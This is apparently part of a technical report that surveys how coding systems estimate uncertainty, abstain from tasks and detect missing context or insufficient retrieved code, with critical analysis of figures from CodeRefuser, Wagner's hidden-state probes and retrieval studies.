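CodeRefuser chooses its thresholds using a calibration set of tasks that have official tests. For each candidate threshold, it works out which of these tasks it would accept and calculates what Zhou and colleagues call the *admission risk*. In this calculation, an accepted task counts as its H@k and a refused task counts as zero.

A threshold might look safe on the calibration tasks by luck, especially if there are many candidates. CodeRefuser therefore tests the hypothesis that a threshold's true average risk is above α, and keeps the threshold only if the calibration results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. If 50 unsafe thresholds each had a 10% chance of passing this test, about five would pass. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 10% by the number of candidates, so each of the 50 has to pass at the 0.2% level. The chance that at least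 one unsafe threshold passes is then at most 10%.

The result is a guarantee of the form

P(average admission risk on new tasks ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of an unsafe threshold, set at 10% by Zhou and colleagues. With their settings, there is at least a 90% chance that the calibration produces a rule whose average risk is no more than 0.2.

The guarantee limits only the average H@3 across all tasks, with refused tasks counted as zero, although Zhou and colleagues sometimes describe it as applying to each accepted task. With a limit of 0.2, if CodeRefuser refuses 30% of tasks, the accepted ones can have an average H@3 of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A rule that refused 80% of tasks would satisfy the limit even if the model failed every accepted task.

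The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. This matters for missing context because, as Richter and Papadakis found, a model can write many programs that all follow the same wrong reading of a task. CodeRefuser will accept such tasks, and its calibration accounts for them only at the rate they occur in the calibration set. If real users' requests omit needed information more often than the benchmark's tasks do, the true risk may exceed the limit.

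Zhou and colleagues calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, a modest change of distribution. With the cluster ratio, precision stayed about the same for CodeLlama and rose for WizardCoder, but it fell from 72% to 67% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 73% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Both datasets consist of short Python problems, and a developer's own project would probably differ from either much more than they differ from each other. Rathnasuriya and Yang advise against reusing calibrated thresholds across models or kinds of work.

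### Test inputs that cause false refusals

CodeRefuser's scores are reliable only if the model writes good test inputs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The description doesn't say what should happen if n is negative. One program might raise an error, another might return 0, and a third might call itself until Python stops it. All three are correct for every valid input, but a test with n = −1 puts them in three clusters. The largest cluster ratio then falls from 1 to 1/3, so CodeRefuser may refuse a task that the model can solve.

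To prevent this, CodeRefuser filters the test inputs in two steps before grouping the programs. It first removes any input on which too many of the programs fail to run. It then ranks the remaining inputs by how much the programs' outputs vary and removes those with the most variation if they exceed a set level. It limits how many inputs the second step can remove, because the programs may disagree on a valid input when the model can't solve the task. In the Fibonacci example, two of the three programs fail on −1, so the first step would remove that input if the allowed share of failures were below two-thirds.

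The filter helped most on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder, where it raised the precision of the cluster ratio from 44% to 73%. The gains were usually smaller, and in a few cases F1 fell slightly.

However, the filter can remove evidence of missing context. If the model's date parsers each handle text that isn't a date differently, the filter may discard that input as invalid. The programs will then agree on the remaining ordinary dates, so CodeRefuser will accept the task. Filtering this way is only reasonable if the user doesn't care about behaviour the description leaves undefined, which is true of a negative Fibonacci number but not of the fallback value.

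### How accurate the refusals are

To decide which tasks each model should have refused, Zhou and colleagues generated 256 programs per task and ran the official tests. They report precision and F1, but deliberately don't use recall as a main measure, because a system can get high recall simply by refusing most tasks. Recall still matters here, and it can be worked out from the other two figures:

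recall = precision × F1 / (2 × precision − F1).

The table gives the results with the filter, as percentages. The recall figures are approximate because the published results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Dataset | Cluster ratio: precision / F1 / recall | Semantic entropy: precision / F1 / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | HumanEval | 72.0 / 69.9 / 68 | 63.6 / 66.7 / 70 |
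| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | MBPP | 66.4 / 66.5 / 67 | 72.7 / 72.9 / 73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | HumanEval | 73.3 / 53.9 / 43 | 47.4 / 50.9 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MBPP | 48.9 / 47.4 / 46 | 48.4 / 52.8 / 58 |
| CodeLlama-7B | HumanEval | 91.7 / 91.7 / 92 | 91.7 / 89.2 / 87 |
| CodeLlama-7B | MBPP | 79.4 / 79.7 / 80 | 72.7 / 76.7 / 81 |
| WizardCoder-33B | HumanEval | 61.4 / 66.1 / 72 | 62.7 / 66.7 / 71 |
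| WizardCoder-33B | MBPP | 69.2 / 63.1 / 58 | 60.3 / 64.7 / 70 |

The high figures for CodeLlama partly reflect how weak it is. It fails about 72% of HumanEval tasks, so refusing every task would be right that often. Qwen2.5-Coder, which fails far fewer, has the lowest F1 on both datasets. If this pattern holds, useful refusals will become harder to produce as models improve, because they will fail less often.

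Refusing every task gives perfect recall, and it can also give a moderate F1. On HumanEval with DeepSeek-Coder, two of the methods that Zhou and colleagues compared with CodeRefuser had a precision of 36.4% and an F1 of 53.4%. A system that refused every task would get the same scores if 36.4% of the tasks should be refused. CodeRefuser is clearly better. Out of 100 such tasks, it would correctly refuse about 25 of the 36 that the model should not attempt and wrongly refuse about 10 of the other 64.

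CodeRefuser gets credit for refusing a task with a complete description if the model would probably fail it. This report counts such a refusal as a false alarm, so these figures don't measure how well CodeRefuser detects missing context.

### Measuring how far programs disagree

CodeRefuser puts two programs in different groups whether they differ on one test input or on all of them. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, take the size of the difference into account. Their distance between two groups of programs is roughly the share of inputs on which the groups give different results, with somewhat lower weights when both crash. The uncertainty score for the first program the model wrote is then

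DSDE = Σ pᵢdᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of programs in each other group and dᵢ is that group's distance from the first program.

In two of their examples, the model's ten programs split into a group of eight and a group of two. On the first task, the groups differed on only one input in ten, a negative number that made two programs crash. The first program, which was correct and in the larger group, scored 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. On the second task, the groups differed on every input, and the first program, which was wrong and in the smaller group, scored 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Measuring distance can therefore reduce the effect of an unimportant input without removing it.

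On LiveCodeBench, DSDE predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 for four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The incoherence measure of Valentin and colleagues scored between 0.53 and 0.69 on the same tasks. DSDE scored 0.67 on BigCodeBench, where He and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini and had to change how they grouped the programs.

He and colleagues turn the score into an abstention policy, which accepts the first program if its uncertainty is below a threshold and rejects it otherwise. They define a "false positive" as a wrong program that the policy accepts. In this report a false positive is an unnecessary flag, so their false positives are closer to missed gaps.

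With GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, the policy's threshold was meant to accept no more than 5% of wrong programs. On tasks not used to choose the threshold, the policy accepted 6.4% of wrong programs on average. Unlike CodeRefuser's procedure, the method for choosing the threshold does not correct for thresholds that look safe by chance.

The policy made the right decision for 74.5% of programs. He et al. don't report how many correct programs it rejected, but we can estimate this from the model's overall pass rate of 49%. Out of 100 programs, about 51 would be wrong, and the policy would reject about 48 of these. To reach 74.5% overall, it would have to accept about 27 of the 49 correct programs and reject the other 22. So a threshold strict enough to catch nearly all the failures would also reject almost half of the correct programs.

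### Two causes with the same score

Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend different responses to different causes of failure. The system should ask the developer if the description is incomplete, look up outside information if the code depends on it, and test the code if it may be wrong. A prediction of failure doesn't show which response is needed.

Suppose four of a model's ten programs are correct on a hard problem with a complete description, and four of its ten date parsers happen to return the fallback value the user wanted. H@3 is 0.17 in both cases, so with a tolerance of 0.2 the model should attempt both tasks, and it would write the date parser without asking for the missing value. If only three programs were correct in each case, the model should refuse both tasks, and the user who asked for the date parser wouldn't know that the description lacked only a fallback value.

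## One score for the answer and another for the question

A harness with one score for whether the model can write correct code and another for whether the task is clear could treat the date parser and the hard problem differently. This would help only if the two scores carried different information. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether they do, using short factual questions rather than code. The five models had 2 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that developers mostly use.

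### Three classes of question

Wagner used SelfAware, a collection that mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Four of the models answered 150 questions of each kind in a few words, and the fifth answered 120 of each. The questions fell into three classes: those the model answered correctly, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. Ideally, a measure of implementation confidence would be low for the wrong answers, and a measure of task confidence low for the unanswerable questions.

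Wagner compared two sources of evidence, *output confidence* and *hidden states*. Output confidence comes from the model's token probabilities. Wagner used the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer and the entropy of the first token, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible first tokens. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. Wagner recorded them at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated any of its answer.

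A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that turns a hidden state into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b using labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden state must contain information that helps predict the label. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it answers.

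Wagner trained the same kind of classifier on the output-confidence measures, so both sources had the benefit of training. The table gives the AUROC on questions not used for training.

| Evidence and what it predicts | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output confidence, answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
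| Hidden states, correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden states, answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Output confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct, but predicted poorly whether the question had an answer. Hidden states predicted answerability almost perfectly and, in the three larger models, also predicted correctness well. The correctness figures are less certain because the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 95% interval for predicting correctness from hidden states runs from 0.42 to 0.75.

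A single confidence threshold cannot separate Gemma's wrong answers from unanswerable questions. On a standardised scale, its output confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, so a threshold that removed the unanswerable questions would also remove most of the wrong answers. The answerability probe averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups, so it grouped the wrong answers with the correct ones.

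That grouping could reflect the training, since the probe's training labels put correct and wrong answers in the same class. Wagner therefore trained another probe on only the correctly answered and unanswerable questions. Although its training data contained no wrong answers, this probe still separated them from the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. It separated correct from wrong answers much less well, at 0.60 to 0.70. This is good evidence that wrong answers and unanswerable questions look different in the hidden states, at least for these questions.

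### How much the wording gives away

SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources from its answerable ones and tend to use different words. Wagner found that a classifier using only the words in each question, and no language model, predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.87. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.94 for a similar classifier on the same collection. So a probe can score 0.98 on SelfAware largely by recognising philosophical or speculative questions.

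Asking the model also worked in some cases. Wagner asked each model whether it could answer the question correctly and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a score. This score predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. The weak results for output confidence therefore apply to the probabilities of an ordinary answer, and asking directly about answerability can be more informative.

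To check whether the probe had learned more than vocabulary, Wagner tested it on factual questions about real and invented countries. Trained on SelfAware, the probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.76, although the questions about invented countries shared no vocabulary with SelfAware's unanswerable ones. Output confidence did better, at 0.90, because it was lower for the unfamiliar names. Wagner ran this test only on Gemma, but the result suggests that output confidence can reveal a problem when a request contains something unfamiliar, unlike a request for a date parser that leaves out the fallback value.

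### Ordinary questions with false premises

A harder test used CREPE, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions assume something false. The questions with and without false premises come from the same forum and similar periods, so their wording reveals much less about which kind they are. Wagner tested each model on 500 questions of each kind.

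Output confidence was close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58. The classifier based only on words scored 0.59. Linear probes scored 0.69 to 0.73, and simpler probes, which use the direction between the two classes' average hidden states, scored 0.74 to 0.78. Asking the models whether a question had a false premise gave 0.64 to 0.67 for four of them and 0.43 for Qwen2.5-3B, which accepted nearly every question as sound.

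Hidden states therefore had a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the SelfAware results suggested. An AUROC in the low 0.7s also leads to many false alarms. Wagner set a threshold meant to let the model answer no more than 15% of questions with false premises. On the four models that passed a statistical check of this limit, the rule let through 7% to 9% of these questions in a separate test, but only 9% to 25% of the questions without false premises.

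### Telling a model to check premises

Wagner then tried to get the models to challenge false premises instead of accepting them. Llama-3.1-8B received 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, none of which had been used to train the probe. With an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false premises. With an added instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it wrongly objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic".

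The instruction made the model object far more often but not much better at recognising when to object. Wagner therefore used a threshold on the probe to choose which questions got the instruction. About 35% did, and the rest got the ordinary prompt. For comparison, Wagner also gave the instruction with the same share of questions chosen at random. The precision column below is calculated from the two challenge rates, with equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions.

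| Model and rule | False premises challenged | False premises missed | Sound questions challenged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction always | 74% | 26% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chosen at random | 26% | 74% | 20% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chosen by probe | 42% | 58% | 14% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction always | 76% | 24% | 78% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chosen at random | 27% | 73% | 27% | 50% |
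| Qwen2.5-7B, chosen by probe | 41% | 59% | 16% | 72% |

Using the probe to choose cut Llama's false-alarm rate from 57% to 14%, but raised the share of false premises that the model missed from 26% to 58%. By the usual definition, precision rose from 56% to 75%, though Wagner writes that it roughly tripled.

Half of the questions in this experiment had false premises, compared with a quarter in the full CREPE test set. If the challenge rates stayed the same, 1,000 questions in CREPE's natural mix would include 250 with false premises. Always giving the instruction would produce about 185 justified challenges and 428 false alarms, for a precision of 30%. Using the probe would produce 105 of each. The probe would prevent about 320 false alarms but miss 80 more false premises, so it would be worth using if missing a false premise is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

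A model can notice that something is wrong without identifying what, so even a justified challenge may not help the user much. Wagner automatically compared the models' objections with corrections written for the dataset. When Llama always had the instruction, only 53% of its explicit challenges to false premises matched a correction, though some of the others may have been right but worded differently.

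### Separate error budgets

CodeRefuser, the refusal system described earlier, limits the average risk across all tasks, but not how many of the errors come from missing context. Suppose 10 of 100 requests lack necessary information, and a system may return wrong programs for up to 10% of all requests. It could stay within the limit without refusing any of the 10 incomplete requests, as long as it made no other mistakes.

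Wagner instead set one limit for unanswerable questions and another for wrong answers. The model answers only if

s_A ≥ τ_A and s_C ≥ τ_C,

where s_A is the answerability score, s_C is the score for expected correctness, and τ_A and τ_C are their thresholds. The rule had to let through at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of wrong answers. The limit for wrong answers is loose because the models were often wrong and there were too few examples to support a tighter one.

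To check the limits, Wagner fixed the thresholds and then tested them on questions that had not been used to choose them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rule let through none of 41 unanswerable questions. The same calculation as for programs that all agree puts the true rate at no more than 7%, with 95% confidence. The rule also let through 3 of 18 wrong answers, or 17%, but with so few examples the upper limit is 38%. We can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold.

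Such a rule also withholds some correct answers. Wagner calls the share of correct answers it lets through *coverage*. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rule with two thresholds had a coverage of 0.75, compared with 0.31 for a threshold on answer confidence alone and 0.44 for one on answerability alone. A rule that combined both signals into a single learned score did slightly better, at 0.81. All four rules met both limits.

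These figures come from only 16 correct answers. The rule with two thresholds let through 12 of them, the combined score 13, and answer confidence alone 5, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.81 is one question. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random divisions of the data, the rule with two thresholds passed the check 68 times, and its coverage averaged 0.59.

The rule with two thresholds failed the check on three of the five other models. It passed on Qwen2.5-14B with a coverage of 0.47. In the paper's results, a threshold on answerability alone also passed on that model, with a coverage of 0.35, although Wagner describes the two-threshold rule as the only one that did.

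The experiment shows that using both signals can be better than using answer confidence alone, but it doesn't show that keeping them separate gives better coverage than combining them. A coding harness could use separate scores to decide whether to look for missing information or test the code, a distinction that a combined score would lose.

### Missing information is a different problem

We can't assume that Wagner's answerability probe would detect a missing fallback value. The user can say what the date parser should return, so the missing value differs from a question nobody can settle, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. Questions with false premises are more like the requests for nonexistent software packages, which call for a correction.

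Kamiński and colleagues used six open-weight models to compare maths problems that lacked a necessary quantity with reading questions whose passage didn't contain the answer. Probes trained on one set of maths problems worked on another, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97. But probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets, which is close to guessing. When they removed the part of the hidden state that the question's wording could predict, the score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They therefore leave open whether models represent the two kinds of unanswerable question separately.

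Some of these results are encouraging for detecting missing context. In one of the maths sets, each unanswerable problem is a lightly edited copy of an answerable one, so wording is almost no help in telling them apart. A classifier based on words did worse than guessing on this set, while probes trained on the same kind of problem worked well. An incomplete description of a program is much more like these problems than like a question about the nature of mathematics.

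But a probe that ranks questions well may still produce many false alarms if its threshold comes from different data. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on some kinds of question and used them to decide when a model should refuse other kinds. With Qwen3.5-9B, the system refused 86% of unanswerable questions but also 64% of answerable ones. It led to the right behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 64% for a one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate.

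### What is known about programming tasks

No study seems to have repeated Wagner's experiment on programming tasks, measuring both signals for correct programs, wrong programs and underspecified descriptions. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* makes the related criticism that earlier research on code could not separate failures caused by the model from those caused by uncertainty in the description. But several studies cover parts of the problem.

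*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict, before the model wrote a program, whether the program would pass. On 444 LiveCodeBench problems, a probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone scored 0.66, perhaps because longer problems are harder, but the probe still scored 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length. The probe did much better than the measures Rathnasuriya and Yang took before generation, although the models and tasks were different. It may mostly detect how hard a problem is for the model, and Di Cicco did not test it on descriptions with information missing.

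*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly hidden sequence. The probes could distinguish passing from failing attempts, but they had no consistent advantage over the models' output confidence.

A correctness probe may also become misleading later in a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers to factual questions, then applied it to later turns. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score seemed to track whether the model kept its answer rather than whether the answer was true. The pattern did not hold up on new questions for four other models, so it may be specific to a few models.

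*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of task confidence on a programming task. It uses models that turn questions into SQL, the language used to query databases. A question is unanswerable if, for instance, the database has no suitable column or the wording has several meanings. The system reads the model's hidden states before the model writes any SQL and refuses questions that seem unanswerable. On a set of clear and ambiguous questions, its F1 score was 80% to 81%.

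On another dataset, TriageSQL, a small neural network of 19 million parameters reached an F1 of 87% as the probe, but a linear probe reached only 70%. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the two classes were about equally common in that test, so putting every question in the positive class would have given an F1 of 67%. The linear probe was therefore barely useful there. Ren and colleagues suggest that a small mismatch, such as one missing column, can be hard to detect when the description of the database is long. A coding agent that has read dozens of files might have the same difficulty.

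The results don't show how many false alarms the SQL system would cause, because Ren and colleagues don't state which class they count as positive. If unanswerable questions are the positive class, the system wrongly refuses about 30% of answerable ones. If answerable questions are the positive class, it refuses almost none of them but lets through about 30% of unanswerable ones. Ren and colleagues also didn't compare the probe with a classifier based only on words.

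Kamiński and colleagues tested models on 423 conversations in which the user reveals one requirement at a time. Of these, 164 asked for small Python functions, and the rest involved maths problems or turning data into sentences. After each message, a probe assessed whether the model had enough information. If it flagged that information was missing, it prompted the model to ask a question. Depending on the model, 74% to 88% of the flags were correct, and the probe caught 68% to 90% of the points where information was missing. These figures combine all three kinds of task, so those for code alone could be better or worse.

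These rates are fairly good, but a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages recognised missing information about as well as the probe. The questions didn't reliably improve the final answers either. With Qwen3.5-9B, success fell from 76% without the probe to 69% with it. Even with perfect detection of missing information, success was only 72%. One reason may be that the simulated user revealed the remaining requirements anyway, so a model that answered too early could correct its answer. A developer who thinks the request is complete won't necessarily provide the missing requirements.

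A coding agent also needs to know whether it can find the missing information itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes predicted whether a task required a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The tasks did not involve programming, and needing a tool differs from needing a project file, but a similar probe might help an agent decide whether to search before asking the user.

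A version of Wagner's experiment for code could pair the original MBPP descriptions with the versions that Larbi and colleagues altered. Since each pair describes the same task, a probe could rely less on subject matter or vocabulary. The experiment would need four classes instead of three, because a program written from an incomplete description can still be correct by luck, as with the date parser. A useful task-confidence score would be low when the description is incomplete and high when it is complete, whether or not the program is correct.

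Even if such a probe worked, many developers couldn't use it themselves. Ren and colleagues note that their method needs access to a model's hidden states, so it suits models that an organisation runs on its own machines. Developers who use a closed model through an online service would generally need the provider to run the probe and report its score.

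## Detecting that the retrieved code is not enough

Sometimes the model lacks a fact about the codebase. For example, the project may already have an internal function that returns the fallback value, but the model has not received it. The harness can check for this kind of gap without access to the model's hidden states by comparing the code the program needs with the code the model has received.

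Such gaps seem to be common. *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 813 programs that failed their tests, written by three reasoning models (o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). It traced 53.6% of the faults in the models' reasoning to the requirements. Missing context made up 55.6% of these, or about 30% of all the faults, and unclear implementation details made up the rest. In one task, the program had to check whether a certain optimisation module was available, but the description didn't name the module. The model made up a placeholder name, and the program failed.

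The people who classified these faults could see the correct programs, which makes it easier to notice what a description left out. The models also worked only from the text that came with each task. A coding agent that could search the project might have found some of the missing items.

### Why similar code may not be sufficient

In *retrieval-augmented code generation*, the harness searches a project or its documentation for passages related to the request and adds them to the model's prompt. It usually ranks the passages by similarity to the request, often by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

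Retrieved code can resemble the request without containing what the program needs. A search for code that turns text into dates might find three other date parsers but miss the function that returns the fallback value, because that function contains no reference to dates.

In *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much different kinds of retrieved code help. They gave models the earlier code in the same file, the project functions that the correct program calls, the five most similar passages in the project, or some combination of these. The table shows GPT-4o mini's pass@1, as a percentage, on two collections of tasks from real projects.

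| What the model received | RepoExec | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 16.6 | 18.3 |
| Similar code | 16.9 | 20.0 |
| Functions the correct program calls | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Earlier code in the same file | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| Same file and called functions | 37.8 | 36.5 |
| All three | 29.9 | 19.6 |

Similar code hardly helped, even though Gu and colleagues used the correct program to find it. Adding it to the other two kinds of code cut the pass rate on CoderEval almost in half with one model, and by less with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models are old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, but the functions a program has to call clearly mattered more than code that resembled the program.

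Retrieved code can also be out of date. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two models passages from an earlier version of a project. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used obsolete helper functions in 15 of 17 tasks and GPT-4.1-mini in 13. Neither did so when the passages were current. Without retrieved code, the models made no obsolete references, but only one of 17 completions passed. The sample is small, but the results show that a passage can closely match the request and still lead the model to write the wrong code.

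High similarity therefore doesn't show that the model has enough information, but low similarity might still be a useful warning. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) tested a rule that returns no files if the best match scores below a threshold. They tested it on 345 requests for which the project contained useful files and 50 real issues whose cause lay outside the project, such as a fault in another library or a mistake by the user.

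With embeddings from a model called Jina, the rule flagged 94% of the 50 outside issues, but also 62% of the 345 answerable requests. This meant 47 correct flags and about 215 false alarms, so 18% of the flags were correct. Qin and Xie counted a request as a success if the search put a useful file in its top 20 results, or if the rule correctly returned nothing. By this measure, the rule reduced Jina's success rate from 49% to 33%, and it also lowered the success rates of the other two search methods.

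### Judging whether a request is answerable

*Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could read the retrieved material and judge if it was enough. Each of the 1,016 test prompts combined a request with descriptions of three functions from a library that models were unlikely to know. A prompt was *answerable* if the descriptions covered everything in the request, *partially answerable* if they covered some of it, and *unanswerable* if they covered none.

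One request was to read a web address over HTTP and then process a CSV file (a plain-text table). The retrieved descriptions included a function for reading web addresses but none for processing CSV files, so the prompt was partially answerable. Kim and colleagues created many of the other incomplete prompts by replacing the necessary descriptions with ones that closely resembled the request but didn't help. A check based on similarity would probably miss these gaps.

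The models did poorly. Without extra training, GPT-3.5 classified 31.2% of the prompts correctly, Llama 3 33.0% and Gemma 36.9%. Random guessing among the three classes would get about 33%. Fine-tuning raised Gemma to 46.7%, but labeling every prompt unanswerable would have scored 48.4%, since 492 of the prompts were unanswerable. This comparison is slightly unfair to Gemma, because its training data contained about equal numbers of each class, so it couldn't learn from that data that unanswerable prompts were more common. Showing the models one example of each class from the same library also improved their accuracy.

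These models were small or already old by 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Larger models of the time had a related weakness on general questions. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered well when the retrieved text was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it was not.

Kim and colleagues also used the judgements to decide which requests to pass to a code generator. The most accurate judge did not always lead to the highest pass rate, partly because the generator could sometimes write a correct program without the missing description, using what it had learned in training. Missing material is therefore a problem only if the model did not learn the same information in training.

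### How a retrieval-confidence layer works

A retrieval-confidence layer (RCL), a design from September 2026, takes this into account. It sits between retrieval and generation and combines two scores. The *coverage* score uses the project's call graph, a map of which functions call which others, to estimate how much of the necessary code the search has found. The *novelty* score estimates how much the request depends on knowledge the model is unlikely to have from training.

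Suppose the date parser needs Python's standard date library and two internal functions, one that returns the fallback value and one that records errors. The search finds only the function that records errors. A simple coverage score would count one of three items as found. Missing the standard library hardly matters, because the model learned it in training. But the internal function for the fallback value wasn't in the training data, so the harness should assign low confidence to the retrieved code.

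If confidence falls below a calibrated threshold, the layer either runs a second, targeted search or labels the output for human review. The call graph can make the second search more precise because a missing link can show which function to look for, whereas a low similarity score only shows that the first search went badly.

A call graph describes existing code, but the program hasn't been written yet. If the search finds another parser that calls the fallback function, the graph can show that the function is missing from the prompt. If nothing in the retrieved code refers to the function, the harness has to predict that the new program will need it. Coverage doesn't measure whether the prompt includes decisions that only the user can make, such as a fallback value that appears nowhere in the project. High coverage also doesn't rule out obsolete code, since an old version of a function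 may have the same name as the current one.

The test set for RCL consists of open-source Java projects with made-up internal functions inserted to imitate a company's private code, so the experimenter knows which functions the model can't have seen. But artificial gaps may be easier to detect than real ones. Qin and Xie also paired 32 requests with the wrong project, and a threshold on a keyword search flagged all 32. The same threshold flagged only 34% of the 50 real issues whose cause lay outside the project. Success on inserted Java functions would therefore be weak evidence that a method works on an ordinary company codebase.

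The baseline for RCL is retrieval by similarity alone, which makes it hard to tell what the confidence score contributes. A second search may improve the code even without the confidence score. A fairer comparison would also give the baseline a second search on every task.

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond "What to Retrieve"*, show why the choice of baseline matters. Their system estimates how uncertain each retrieved passage is and ranks it by

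relevance × usefulness of its source × (1 − 0.5 × uncertainty),

so a passage with the maximum uncertainty of 1 keeps half its score. The system also tests the programs it writes and tries to repair them if they all fail. With GPT-4o mini, it solved 25 of 32 tasks, compared with 18 for plain retrieval. But a system that had the same tests and repairs, and no uncertainty scores, also solved 25. On ten tasks where the project code was incomplete, that simpler system did much better. The tests and repairs could therefore account for the whole improvement over plain retrieval.

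### What review overhead counts

A harness that flags code for human review can make two kinds of error: returning wrong code as high-confidence, or sending correct code to a reviewer. *Review overhead* counts the second kind. As with precision and recall, neither error count is very informative without the other.

Suppose a harness produces 100 programs, 70 of them correct. It flags 24 of the 30 wrong programs and 14 of the correct ones. The review overhead is 14 programs, or 20% of the correct ones, and six wrong programs are not flagged. If each review takes ten minutes, the developer spends 140 minutes checking correct code.

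Review overhead is a good measure of wasted reviewing time, but it doesn't reliably show whether the harness detects missing context, because it counts flags on correct programs. If the model never saw an internal function but guessed its name correctly, a flag is justified, yet it adds to the overhead because the program is correct. If the model had all the code it needed and made an ordinary mistake, a flag about missing context is a false alarm, but it doesn't add to the overhead because the program is wrong.

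### Searching again before asking

When the missing item is in the project, the system can respond to a warning by first searching again, which takes none of the developer's time. A false alarm then does much less harm. In the earlier example, where a wrong guess wasted 60 minutes, a question was worth asking if the chance of a gap was above about 10%. Suppose we count a search as 15 seconds of lost time and it prevents only 40% of the loss, because it often fails. Searching is then worthwhile if the chance of a gap is above 0.25/(0.4 × 60), or about 1%. A warning with too many false alarms to justify interrupting a person could still be good enough to trigger a search.

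Agents often miss code that a different search method could find. Qin and Xie examined 287 tasks in which an agent had to find the relevant files in a project. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, reached none of the needed files in 27% of the tasks. In about three-fifths of those, a single embedding search returned at least one needed file in its top 20 results, though the agent would still have had to pick it out from the rest.

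Agents may also stop searching too early. In a small trial on 45 tasks, Qin and Xie varied the files they gave an agent running GPT-5.5 at the start. With no starting files, the agent made 3.7 tool calls on average and reached a needed file in 51% of tasks. With randomly chosen files that it did not need, it reached a needed file in 73% of tasks, apparently because it searched more, making 8.5 calls on average. With the results of a keyword search, it reached a needed file in 80% of tasks. They ran each condition only once per task, so the exact differences are uncertain.

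Coding agents can find some of the code a task needs and miss the rest. *ContextBench* (2026) tests agents on difficult issues from real projects, for which experts marked the code needed to resolve each issue. Depending on the model and the agent software, agents found 59% to 73% of the needed files on average, but only 31% to 61% of the needed lines. They also often read relevant code and then failed to use it. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

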